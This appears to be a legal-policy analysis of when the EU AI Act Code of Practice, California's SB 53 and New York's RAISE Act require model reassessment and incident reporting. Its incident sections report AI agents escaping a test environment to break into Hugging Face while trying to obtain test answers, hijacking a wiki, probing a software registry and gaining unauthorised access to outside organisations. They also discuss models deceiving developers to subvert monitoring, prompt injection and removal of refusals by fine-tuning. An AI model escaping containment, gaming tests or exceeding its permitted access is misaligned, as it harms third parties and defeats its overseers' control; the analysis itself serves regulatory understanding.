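Another company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats a modification that uses more than one-third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the company would have to use more than 2 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the model carries systemic risk, the threshold is one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification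 would affect the risk. It expects companies to reach this threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

The criterion would be a poor test of whether a change is material, because a developer can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Comparing the original and modified models directly would work better. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) discusses comparing the models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, as well as using proxies such as compute and data. The paper was written for the Commission's research service and addresses when a modified model becomes a new one, but signatories could use the same comparisons to judge materiality.

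### A new prompt, a new tool and a weaker filter

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. Signatories to the Code must include it in the Model Report, so any rewrite makes the report slightly out of date. They need to reassess only if the rewrite undermines the case for accepting the risks. An instruction to give shorter answers would not do that, but an instruction to carry out long tasks without asking the user to confirm each step could, because it reduces human oversight. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a new prompt on its own is unlikely to count as a substantial modification unless it allows a use that the transparency report does not cover.

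Adding a web browser or the ability to run code is a clearer case under the Code, which names additional tools as an example. OpenAI's practice in 2025 varied. *Deep research* describes new evaluations that OpenAI ran before launching a research tool that browses the web, with extra tests for the risks of browsing. It did less for a version of o3 that operates a computer for the user. The *o3 CUA system card* says this version had minimal additional training and "inherits" the original model's ratings for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI did repeat a test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page hijack the model, and measured a susceptibility of 20%, compared with 23% for the previous version.

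Whether the new version should inherit the original model's ratings depends on how the developer tested the original. If the testers had already given it comparable tools, the old ratings should hold. If not, the new version's limited extra training is a weak argument for keeping them, because tools can make a model more capable without any training. Developers may also point out that customers could already attach their own browsers through the API, but this supports keeping the ratings only if the original assessment took those customers into account.

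A loosened safety filter is harder to classify under the Code. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks many biology students, so the developer relaxes it, and the share of dangerous requests that get through rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The model's capabilities and propensities do not change. The Code lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under "affordances and other systemic risk sources", without specifying which of the two it is. Under either category, if the developer relied on the filter when it accepted the biological risk, a tenfold rise in failures undermines its justification for accepting that risk. The change is also deliberate, and the glossary counts versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, so the developer should reassess before it relaxes the filter.

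The American wording fits a filter less well, because a filter is usually separate software that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Any commitments about the filter in the developer's framework are binding, so they are more likely to restrain the developer.

### More computation and the disputed releases

Suppose a developer lets its model reason for ten times as long before it answers. This can improve the model's results considerably, even though it changes neither the weights nor the training compute on which the European and American thresholds are based. The Code names inference compute as a possible source of material change. If testers tried the model at several levels of inference compute, up to ten times the usual amount, and its scores levelled off early, the assessment already covers the change. If the scores were still rising at the highest level tested, the assessment shows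 only a minimum of what the model can do. Signatories are supposed to adjust inference compute in their tests to bring out the model's full capabilities, so a developer that has tested properly should know which case applies.

OpenAI has released several "pro" versions of its models with little or no separate assessment. These versions appear to use the same weights as the standard model, with extra software that generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. OpenAI released o3-pro without its own system card and referred readers to the card for o3 because the underlying model was the same. It also did not rerun its safety evaluations for the pro version of GPT-5, on the grounds that the standard version's results were "strong proxies".

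In 2026 the post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* criticised the release of the pro version of GPT-5.4. One commenter thought OpenAI had probably reasoned that if the underlying model is safe to release, it must be safe even when hostile users build similar software around it, so OpenAI's own software should add no danger. This argument is reasonable if the testers built such software and gave it plenty of computing power, but weaker if they tested only the standard version. The commenter also accepts that outsiders cannot recreate OpenAI's exact software.

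Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had objected to the missing o3-pro card on different grounds. He argued that a system card is supposed to cover more than the model, and that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. The Code partly meets this objection, because a signatory must be able to justify its key decisions to the AI Office, but the public may never see that explanation. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* proposes that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation run standard tests on every major release that lacks a substantive system card, and publish the results.

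Google faced similar criticism in early 2026 over an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, from November 2025, had said the company was giving safety testers access to the first version before offering it to subscribers. The upgrade scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 37.5% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro in November. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz found no safety results at launch and quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who thought it would be "nuts" if Google had not produced a system card given the jump in capabilities.

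Google may have run tests without publishing the results. But SB 53 was already in force, and if the upgrade was a substantially modified version, Google had to publish a transparency report by the time it deployed the upgrade. The improvement in scores is a good argument that it was substantially modified, although general benchmarks do not measure catastrophic risk directly.

### Many small updates

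Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks in a hacking test when its developer assesses it, and the developer treats a rise of five percentage points as material. The developer then releases ten updates, each adding two points. If it compares each update only with the one before, it never finds a material change, even though the model ends up solving 60% of the tasks.

The Code largely prevents this. Its test is whether the justification in the Model Report still holds, and that justification rests on the model as the signatory last assessed it. The developer must therefore compare each update with the original 40%. The third update brings the total rise to six points, so the developer has to finish a reassessment before releasing it. The six-month schedule for a signatory's most capable models provides a second check. A signatory can skip a scheduled Model Report update if the model has not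 changed, but this exception, unlike the general test, omits the word "materially", so even minor changes rule it out.

A signatory probably also cannot avoid the problem by using each version as the reference for the next under the exemption for similarly safe models. A reference model must have completed the full assessment unless the model predates the Code, and a version that qualified through the exemption may have skipped parts of it.

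A developer reassessing a model after a series of small updates need not repeat every test. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, says the company made small improvements to a near-final version before release. OpenAI judged that its conclusions from adversarial testing and two persuasion studies with human participants still held, and it ran all its other evaluations on the final version. A signatory could do the same, but it would need some evidence that the changes had not affected the results it was reusing.

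The American statutes do not make clear which earlier version an updated model should be compared with. An "existing frontier model" could be the last version the developer reported on or simply the previous release. In the hacking example, a developer that compares each update with the last reported version would publish a new transparency report at the third update, while a developer that compares it with the previous release might never publish one. California's liberal-construction clause favours comparison with the last reported version. In New York, a large developer's detailed description of its method should at least show the regulator which version it uses.

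## Serious incidents and near misses

Developers can assess a planned model change before it takes effect, but they learn of an incident only after it happens, sometimes from the victim. They must then decide whether to report it to a regulator and whether to reassess the model, and one duty can apply without the other. Under the Code, some events that a signatory need not report are still grounds for reassessment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report certain incidents, but neither directly requires a new assessment.

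### What counts as an incident

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

1. the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
3. the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
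4. serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to make an event a serious incident, so the definition includes events far smaller than a systemic risk. Disruption to infrastructure counts on its own only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI agent takes a regional power grid offline and engineers restore it the next day, the disruption is serious but not irreversible, so the event counts only if it led to another harm in the definition, such as the death of a patient on a home ventilator.

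The definition of a serious incident, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), refers to an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", meaning a finished product, whereas Article 55 binds the providers of models. The Code addresses this by covering cases where the involvement of the signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk AI systems suggests how broadly "indirectly" might be read. It treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not otherwise have occurred in the form it did, and it includes secondary effects. The guidance does not cover general-purpose models, as a summary on the legal news site Mondaq notes, but it interprets the same definition.

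The Code also defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Suppose an AI agent that runs a water company's pumps issues a command to shut them all down, but the command never takes effect. The definition doesn't specify how close the harm must have come, so read literally, it covers this event whatever prevented the shutdown. But what prevented it matters a great deal for the risk assessment. If the command failed because of a safeguard that the developer had relied on in its Model Report, the event is some evidence that the safeguard works. If an engineer happened to see the command and cancelled it, the developer's reasons for accepting the risk are weaker than it thought.

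The Code defines a "similar model" as a general-purpose model that the signatory assumes, based on the public and private information available to it, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. The model can belong to another company, and it need not be powerful enough to pose systemic risk itself.

The American term is "critical safety incident". SB 53 and the RAISE Act define it identically, as does Illinois's SB 315, according to the legal research institute LawAI. The definition has four kinds:

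1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes to or copying of them, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
2. harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk materializes;
3. death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model;
4. a frontier model's deception of its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the model was not in a test meant to provoke such deception and the way it acted shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

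LawAI notes that three of the four kinds require actual harm. The second kind implies harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, such as more than $1 billion in property damage. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to either state. California uses a wider version of the first kind, in which property damage is enough, but only in SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers.

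Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that requires no harm, so it is the nearest American equivalent to a near miss. The category is still narrow, because lying to a user does not count. A developer that catches a model disabling its monitoring and hiding the fact must also decide whether this demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and it can hardly do so without comparing the new evidence with its earlier assessment. However, the statutes don't require a formal reassessment at this point.

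### Reporting deadlines

Under the Code, the deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm. California and New York each set a standard deadline and a shorter one for emergencies. New York's deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| Rules | Event | First report due within | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
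| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| The Code | Death | 10 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovers the incident |
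| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovers that the incident poses this risk |

Suppose an AI agent escapes its user's control and switches off a building's ventilation, killing someone. On 1 March 2027 the developer, which has signed the Code, learns that its model caused the death. It must report to New York by 4 March, to the AI Office by 11 March and to California by 16 March. If the agent is still running and could kill someone else, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 2 March.

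The Code's deadlines allow for exceptional circumstances, but a signatory cannot wait for certainty that its model was the cause, because suspecting this "with reasonable likelihood" is enough. New York's rule is similar because the 72 hours can start before the developer reaches a formal conclusion. California's term "discovering" is less clear. A developer could argue that it discovers a critical safety incident only when its lawyers decide that the event qualifies as one, though this reading would let a company extend its deadline by deliberating slowly.

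The EU sets no fixed deadline for a developer that has not signed the Code to report a serious incident. Article 55 requires the developer to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal).

Under Measure 9.1, signatories must also look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report incidents to them.

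### Whether an incident obliges a reassessment

The Code links incident reporting to reassessment by requiring signatories to find out what went wrong. The first report covers basic facts, including the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the signatory's response. Measure 9.2 also requires a root cause analysis, which describes the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. Signatories must include this analysis in their intermediate reports once it is available, and at the latest in the final report. Intermediate reports are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolution.

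Signatories must investigate causes and effects "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment". This investigation involves less than the four steps of a full assessment, but signatories must use the findings. The Code requires them to take incident information into account when they decide whether to deepen an assessment, when they identify risks, and when they estimate how probable and severe those risks are.

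An incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and "to assess and mitigate systemic risks related to it". A company that fixes the immediate fault without assessing the related systemic risks must therefore keep sending the AI Office updates every four weeks.

The most direct ground for reassessment is in Measure 7.6, which gives serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar model as an example. On a literal reading, either a serious incident or a near miss is enough by itself.

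This ground is much wider than the duty to report. Suppose two signatories sell comparable coding agents. One company's agent deletes a hospital's patient records, and a patient dies because treatment is delayed. That company must report the death within 10 days and reassess its model. The other company has nothing to report, but it has grounds to reassess its model, starting with whether its agent would have done the same. If its agent cannot delete anything without a person's approval, and recent tests show that this safeguard works, the reassessment may be short.

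The second company may never learn enough to act. Incident reports to the AI Office are confidential, and GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU regime does not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. The similar-model ground will therefore mostly apply to incidents that become public.

Reassessment after a near miss is also hard to enforce, because signatories do not have to report near misses separately. They only have to include patterns from their monitoring, such as near-miss data, when they report a serious incident to which those patterns can reasonably be connected. If no serious incident follows, the AI Office may first learn of a near miss from the updated Model Report, which it will not receive if the company wrongly decides that no reassessment is necessary.

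SB 53 and the RAISE Act require much less after a report. A developer that learns more about an incident "may" file an amended report, so even correcting the first account is optional. A large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and if the company commits there to reassessing the model, it must do so. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they don't need a framework, so they have no such commitments. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, even for failing to report an incident.

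### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the models were taking an internal test of their cybersecurity skills and were trying to obtain the answers. It quotes OpenAI as calling the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes an intrusion that spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI said it had neither instructed nor foreseen this behaviour. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident database, records that no customer data was stolen.

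Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published an account of it. OpenAI said it became aware of the problem only afterward. Under the Code, the reporting period would therefore start when OpenAI learned, or had good reason to suspect, that its models were responsible, rather than on the weekend of the attack.

The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI first attributed the break-in to a combination of models, including the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. In a later technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), the company found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". The legal dispute depends partly on how responsibility is divided among the models.

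OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. Its handling of two other events suggests that it had no settled threshold for doing so:

- In May, according to independent security researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt. A Commission spokesperson said the company had filed no formal report, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed on 18 September.
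- OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki and used it as a discussion forum. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this event either. But Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* had quoted a Commission spokesperson on 7 September as confirming that it had, which is probably the more reliable account.

The wiki takeover caused no measurable harm, so OpenAI may have reported it without being required to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that one reason a company might do this is that the Code's recitals say reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. A report to the AI Office is therefore weak evidence that the developer considered the event a serious incident.

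### Whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report

Lawyers disagree about whether the break-in caused the right kind of harm, and about whether the Act applies to it at all.

Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that the incident caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, so the definition arguably does not cover it. The incident might still fall under the fundamental-rights part of the definition if it involved an infringement of data-protection obligations, since protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU and HSF Kramer considers data-protection law to apply in the usual way when an attack has no human attacker. But a company that suffers a break-in has not necessarily infringed any legal obligations, and it is unclear whether OpenAI did.

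The Code provides a better argument for a duty to report. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and gives cyberattacks as an example. But the AI Act's list of harms does not mention such breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definition precedence in any conflict. Two readings would reconcile the texts. On the narrow reading, the deadline only speeds up the report of a breach that also causes one of the four harms, so a breach that causes serious property damage must be reported within five days instead of 15. On the broad reading, a serious breach is a serious incident even if it causes none of those harms.

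The broad reading better fits the Code's other example, a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, which may not injure anyone or damage anything. Fischer and Presta report that the Commission's non-binding guidelines also include cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code's recitals, signatories should interpret it in line with AI Office guidance, so a signatory such as OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the narrow reading. A developer bound only by the Act would have a stronger case for not reporting.

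The other dispute concerns Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the reporting rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible.

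The exemption may not cover part of the incident. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe. If it was already on the market when the test took place, the exemption does not cover it. The research model may have contributed more to the incident, but the Code's deadlines apply even where a model's involvement led to the harm only indirectly.

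The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that its developer meant to contain (MLex, 2026). OpenAI could say that it never chose to test its models on real systems. But it would be odd if the Act applied to a planned real-world test and not to a laboratory test that the developer failed to contain.

Even the research model may not be exempt. Andrš argues that the Act can cover models used only inside a company. If the research model came from the same pre-training run as a released one, the two might also count as a single model under the Commission's guidelines, and that model was already on the market.

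The exemption is therefore a weak defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, if it was on sale at the time, and a stronger one for the research model. The more serious objection to a duty to report is that the break-in caused none of the harms the Act lists. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, still considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The AI Office's investigation may settle whether the break-in had to be reported.

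### Why SB 53 did not cover the break-in

California officials said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Their position is largely consistent with the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The first and third kinds of incident, which concern access to model weights and loss of control, require death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither.

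The break-in partly resembles the second kind of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and the break-in appears to have involved both. But the damage was far below the required $1 billion. The California Legislature set that threshold to identify risks worth assessing in advance. By also using it to define incidents, the Legislature excluded most smaller events that would have warned of such a risk.

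The remaining kind of incident, deception of the developer, is the only one that leaves much room for doubt. LawAI thinks it "far from clear" whether the break-in triggered mandatory reporting. OpenAI could not confidently rely on the exception for evaluations, because a test designed to elicit hacking is not necessarily designed to elicit deception of the developer. But leaving a test environment is not in itself deceptive. The incident would count only if the models misled OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, and did so in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The increased risk is easier to argue than the deception, given the hacking ability the models had just shown.

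The RAISE Act was not in force in July 2026, and it would probably have made no difference if it had been. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting the same four kinds of incident, so New York would receive reports sooner but would not receive more of them. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

### Reassessment after the break-in

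Most of the European dispute does not matter for reassessment. If the break-in was not a serious incident, it was almost certainly a near miss, because models that had broken into another company's internal systems could have destroyed property or exposed personal data. Measure 7.6 lists both serious incidents and near misses as grounds for reassessment. So if GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, OpenAI had grounds to reassess it, whether or not it had to send the AI Office an incident report.

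The exemption for testing would not change this, because Measure 7.6 does not require the incident to be reportable or the similar model to be on the market. An unreleased model's conduct in a test can be a reason to reassess a released model if the two are materially similar. OpenAI might dispute the similarity, since it described the pre-release model as more capable, but that objection would not apply to a released model that itself took part in the incident.

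Other signatories may also have had grounds to reassess. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during the same summer. If the two companies' models are materially similar, each company's incident is a ground for the other to reassess. Either company might find that the version it sells has safeguards the test version lacked and that the risks remain acceptable, but it would still have to go through the four steps and explain that conclusion in an updated Model Report.

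The wiki takeover may not even be a near miss, because it is hard to see how agents posting messages on a wiki could have led to a serious incident. But if OpenAI had assumed in its assessment that its agents would not take over other people's websites, the takeover suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate, which Measure 7.6 lists as a separate ground.

In California, by contrast, developers do not have to report an event unless it is a critical safety incident. SB 53 did not itself require OpenAI to reassess its models after the break-in, so any obligation to do so had to come from the company's own framework.

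## Whether detected misuse must be reported as an incident

In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, whereas the models that broke into Hugging Face acted without instructions from anyone. A misused model may work exactly as its developer designed it. None of the three regimes has a separate reporting category for misuse. Signatories to the Code must report it if it leads to one of the harms that make an incident serious, such as a single death. It is unsettled whether they must also report a cyberattack that causes no such harm. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a report only if misuse causes harm on an enormous scale, or in a few unusual situations where it injures someone. New York's 2025 text would have required reports much earlier.

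### Four outcomes

Suppose a criminal group asks a model to help it break into hospital computers and extort money. By the time the developer notices, one of four things has happened:

1. The model refused, and the group got nothing.
2. The model wrote part of the malicious code before the developer closed the account.
3. The group broke into one hospital, copied its patient files and collected a ransom.
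4. The attack spread through hundreds of hospitals, and more than 50 patients died.

| Outcome | The Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Refused attempt | No report | No report |
| Attempt blocked after partial help | No report unless the help later contributes to a serious incident | No report unless the help later contributes to a critical safety incident |
| Completed misuse with limited harm | Report if someone dies or another listed harm follows; unsettled for a cyberattack without such harm | Usually no report, even after a death |
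| Completed misuse with mass harm | Report | Report a weapons attack if the model gave expert-level help; report a cyberattack or other listed crime only if nobody meaningfully supervised the model |

Partial help is harder to classify than it looks in the table, because a developer sees only its own part of an attack. A group that loses its account can finish the attack with another company's model. If a patient dies from the attack two months later, the first model may have contributed indirectly, and a signatory that learns of this must report the death. Signatories have to watch police and media reports for such events, but they will rarely be able to connect a death to an account they closed unless investigators publish technical evidence from the attack.

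If a group whose request was refused later gets the help it wanted and causes a serious incident, the signatory's report on that incident must include related patterns from its monitoring, such as the earlier refusals.

### Misuse under the AI Act and the Code

A crime committed with a model can probably count as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, although the article lists harms and does not mention misuse. A developer might argue that it doesn't count because the system did what its user asked. This argument is weak because the word "incident" would add nothing to the definition if it covered only malfunctions. The Code also assumes that misuse can cause incidents. When signatories track serious incidents, they have to consider the monitoring methods that Samwald and colleagues list, which include collecting information about breaches of a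 model's use restrictions and "subsequent incidents arising from such breaches". Signatories' root cause analysis must also cover any circumvention of safeguards, which is usually done by someone trying to misuse the model.

Whether misuse must be reported therefore depends on the harm and whether the model led to it. If someone fatally poisons a relative by following a model's advice, the signatory has 10 days to report the death, even though one poisoning falls far short of a systemic risk. The developer could argue that the poisoner would have found the same advice in a library. That argument may rule out a causal link in some cases, but the AI Act has no counterpart to the American exclusion for publicly accessible information.

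Theft of personal data is more common. The Act counts an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious harm, and it does not require the infringer to be the developer or the victim. A criminal who copies patient files and threatens to publish them is probably breaking EU data-protection law, if that law applies to the criminal. There is therefore a stronger case for treating data theft through misuse as a serious incident than for treating the Hugging Face break-in as one, since the break-in involved no human attacker. The objection is that this would make almost any theft of European personal data reportable, however small, if a model had helped. The wording allows that result, because the Act requires harm to health or property to be "serious" but does not require this of infringements.

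It is least clear whether developers must report cyberattacks that cause none of the listed harms, such as the theft of a software company's source code but no personal data. As with the Hugging Face break-in, the duty to report depends on the Code's five-day deadline for serious breaches "including" cyberattacks. The Code's glossary strengthens the case for reporting, because it defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term covers. The provision therefore covers attacks on outsiders as well as thefts from the developer. Taken literally, it would cover every successful attack, even one that yields a single password, so "serious" must still exclude some.

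A developer can still rely on the Act's definition, which prevails in any conflict. Euractiv noted in September 2026 that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require reporting. Until the AI Office or a court settles this, a signatory would be sensible to report any large attack in which its model played a substantial part.

Misuse also complicates the Code's deadlines. After an accident, a signatory usually hears about the harm first, then works out whether its model was involved. With misuse, it often knows from its own records what the model did, but not whether the attack succeeded. The deadline depends on when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, and until there is harm there is arguably no incident. On that reading, the five or ten days start when the signatory has good reason to suspect that the misuse led to harm,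 not when its monitoring system flags a suspicious user.

### Why misuse rarely meets the American threshold

Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" fits misuse best. An attack must meet several conditions to qualify, and most real attacks would fail more than one.

The first obstacle is scale. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so if a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a model's help and kills three people, the risk that the California Legislature defined has not materialised. The legislature used the words "death or bodily injury" for two other kinds of incident, so it could easily have set the lower threshold here. Someone could still argue that a smaller harm is enough if it comes from the same kind of danger, and California's liberal-construction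 clause gives this argument a little support.

The harm must also arise from a single incident. A self-spreading program that damages 10,000 companies is plausibly one incident, but a gang that extorts 10,000 companies one at a time has probably caused 10,000 separate incidents, even if the total damage is the same.

Much of the cost of a cyberattack may not count, because the statutes require damage to property or loss of it. Property can be intangible, but a company whose files have been copied still has the files. Cancelled operations and weeks of lost business are also hard to describe as property damage. The 2025 text used a broader phrase, "damages to rights in money or property".

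An attack that passes these tests may still fail the last one. Cyberattacks and the listed crimes count only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so meaningful human involvement of any one of these kinds takes the attack outside the definition. If criminals approve each stage, the developer does not have to report the attack, even if it causes $2 billion in damage.

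A court would probably hold that a closely supervised cyberattack falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The statute refers to *human* oversight without requiring the human to be well-intentioned. The first item in the definition also covers a model that assists people with weapons, while the second covers a model's own conduct, and the contrast looks deliberate. There is still a respectable argument for the opposite reading. Legislators presumably saw human oversight as a safeguard, and a criminal's oversight does not make anyone safer. California's findings also give AI-enabled hacking as an example of catastrophic risk.

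Three unusual forms of misuse face a lower threshold, because a single injury could be enough:

- **Stolen weights.** If thieves copy a model's weights and use the model to hurt someone, the theft has arguably resulted in bodily injury.
- **Altered weights.** Suppose a developer lets anyone download a model but its licence forbids removing the safeguards. If someone removes them and then uses the model to injure a person, this may be an unauthorised modification that results in injury. The developer could reply that the provision is about break-ins, as its references to unauthorised access and exfiltration suggest.
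- **Hijacked agents.** An attacker might plant hidden instructions that take over another person's AI agent and cause an injury. The user has lost control of the model, though the statutes do not say whether "loss of control" includes control passing to a criminal.

In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, New York Governor Hochul wrote that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The amending bill contains no such clause, but the memo is some evidence that the negotiators expected developers to report incidents involving such models.

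New York's "reasonable belief" standard, which Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists among the differences from California, requires the developer to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has already happened. Believing that one is becoming more likely is not enough, so the standard does not lower the threshold.

California officials appear to accept a high threshold for reporting incidents. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to cover all security breaches at AI companies. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

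### Extortion, espionage and a theft of government data

Developers' threat reports describe some of the misuse they detect. Two of Anthropic's reports from 2025 and a case from early 2026 show how the definitions apply to real events. The two earlier cases happened before SB 53 took effect, so this section considers what the current rules would require if the same thing happened again.

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which data to take and how much to demand.

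This case would fall far short of the American threshold. Extortion is one of the listed crimes, but even if each of the 17 victims had paid $1 million, the total would have been $17 million, less than 2% of the amount required. The criminal also directed the operation. The case would still probably be reportable under the Code. A ransom of several hundred thousand dollars is serious harm to the property of a small clinic that pays it, and any stolen patient files covered by EU data-protection law would be another ground for reporting.

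The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is a better test of the American wording on human oversight. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each intrusion.

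Although the AI did most of the work, the attack arguably had meaningful supervision, because people decided whether to go ahead at the most important stages, and a brief decision can still be meaningful. That might not hold if they approved every request without reading it, and the developer would have difficulty telling from its records whether they did. In this case, the level of supervision would not affect the duty to report, because nothing suggests deaths or damage on the required scale. Whether the Code requires a report is also uncertain. Espionage often injures nobody and leaves the victim's property intact, so unless the group took personal data protected by EU law, the duty would depend mainly on the disputed deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

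The 2026 case became public in February, when Bloomberg reported findings by an outside security company, Gambit Security, that a hacker had used Claude for about a month to attack Mexican government agencies. Gambit said the hacker took around 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken into their systems.

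SB 53 was in force by then, but it does not cover this kind of theft, for the same reasons as the other two. The location of the victims matters more under the European rules, because the fundamental-rights part of the definition covers only breaches of obligations under EU law, which would not normally govern Mexican tax records. A theft of the same size from a European tax office would therefore be easier to classify as a serious incident, even if the model played the same part in it. The definition does not tie deaths or property damage to EU law.

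Anthropic published its two 2025 reports voluntarily. GovAI similarly observes that the public learned of the 2026 agent break-ins only through independent research and through disclosures by developers, hacked companies and government evaluators.

### The "safety incident" in New York's 2025 text

The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. The text, Senate bill S6953-B, defined this as a known case of critical harm, or an event of one of four kinds that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

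1. a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
2. theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
3. a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
4. unauthorised use of a frontier model.

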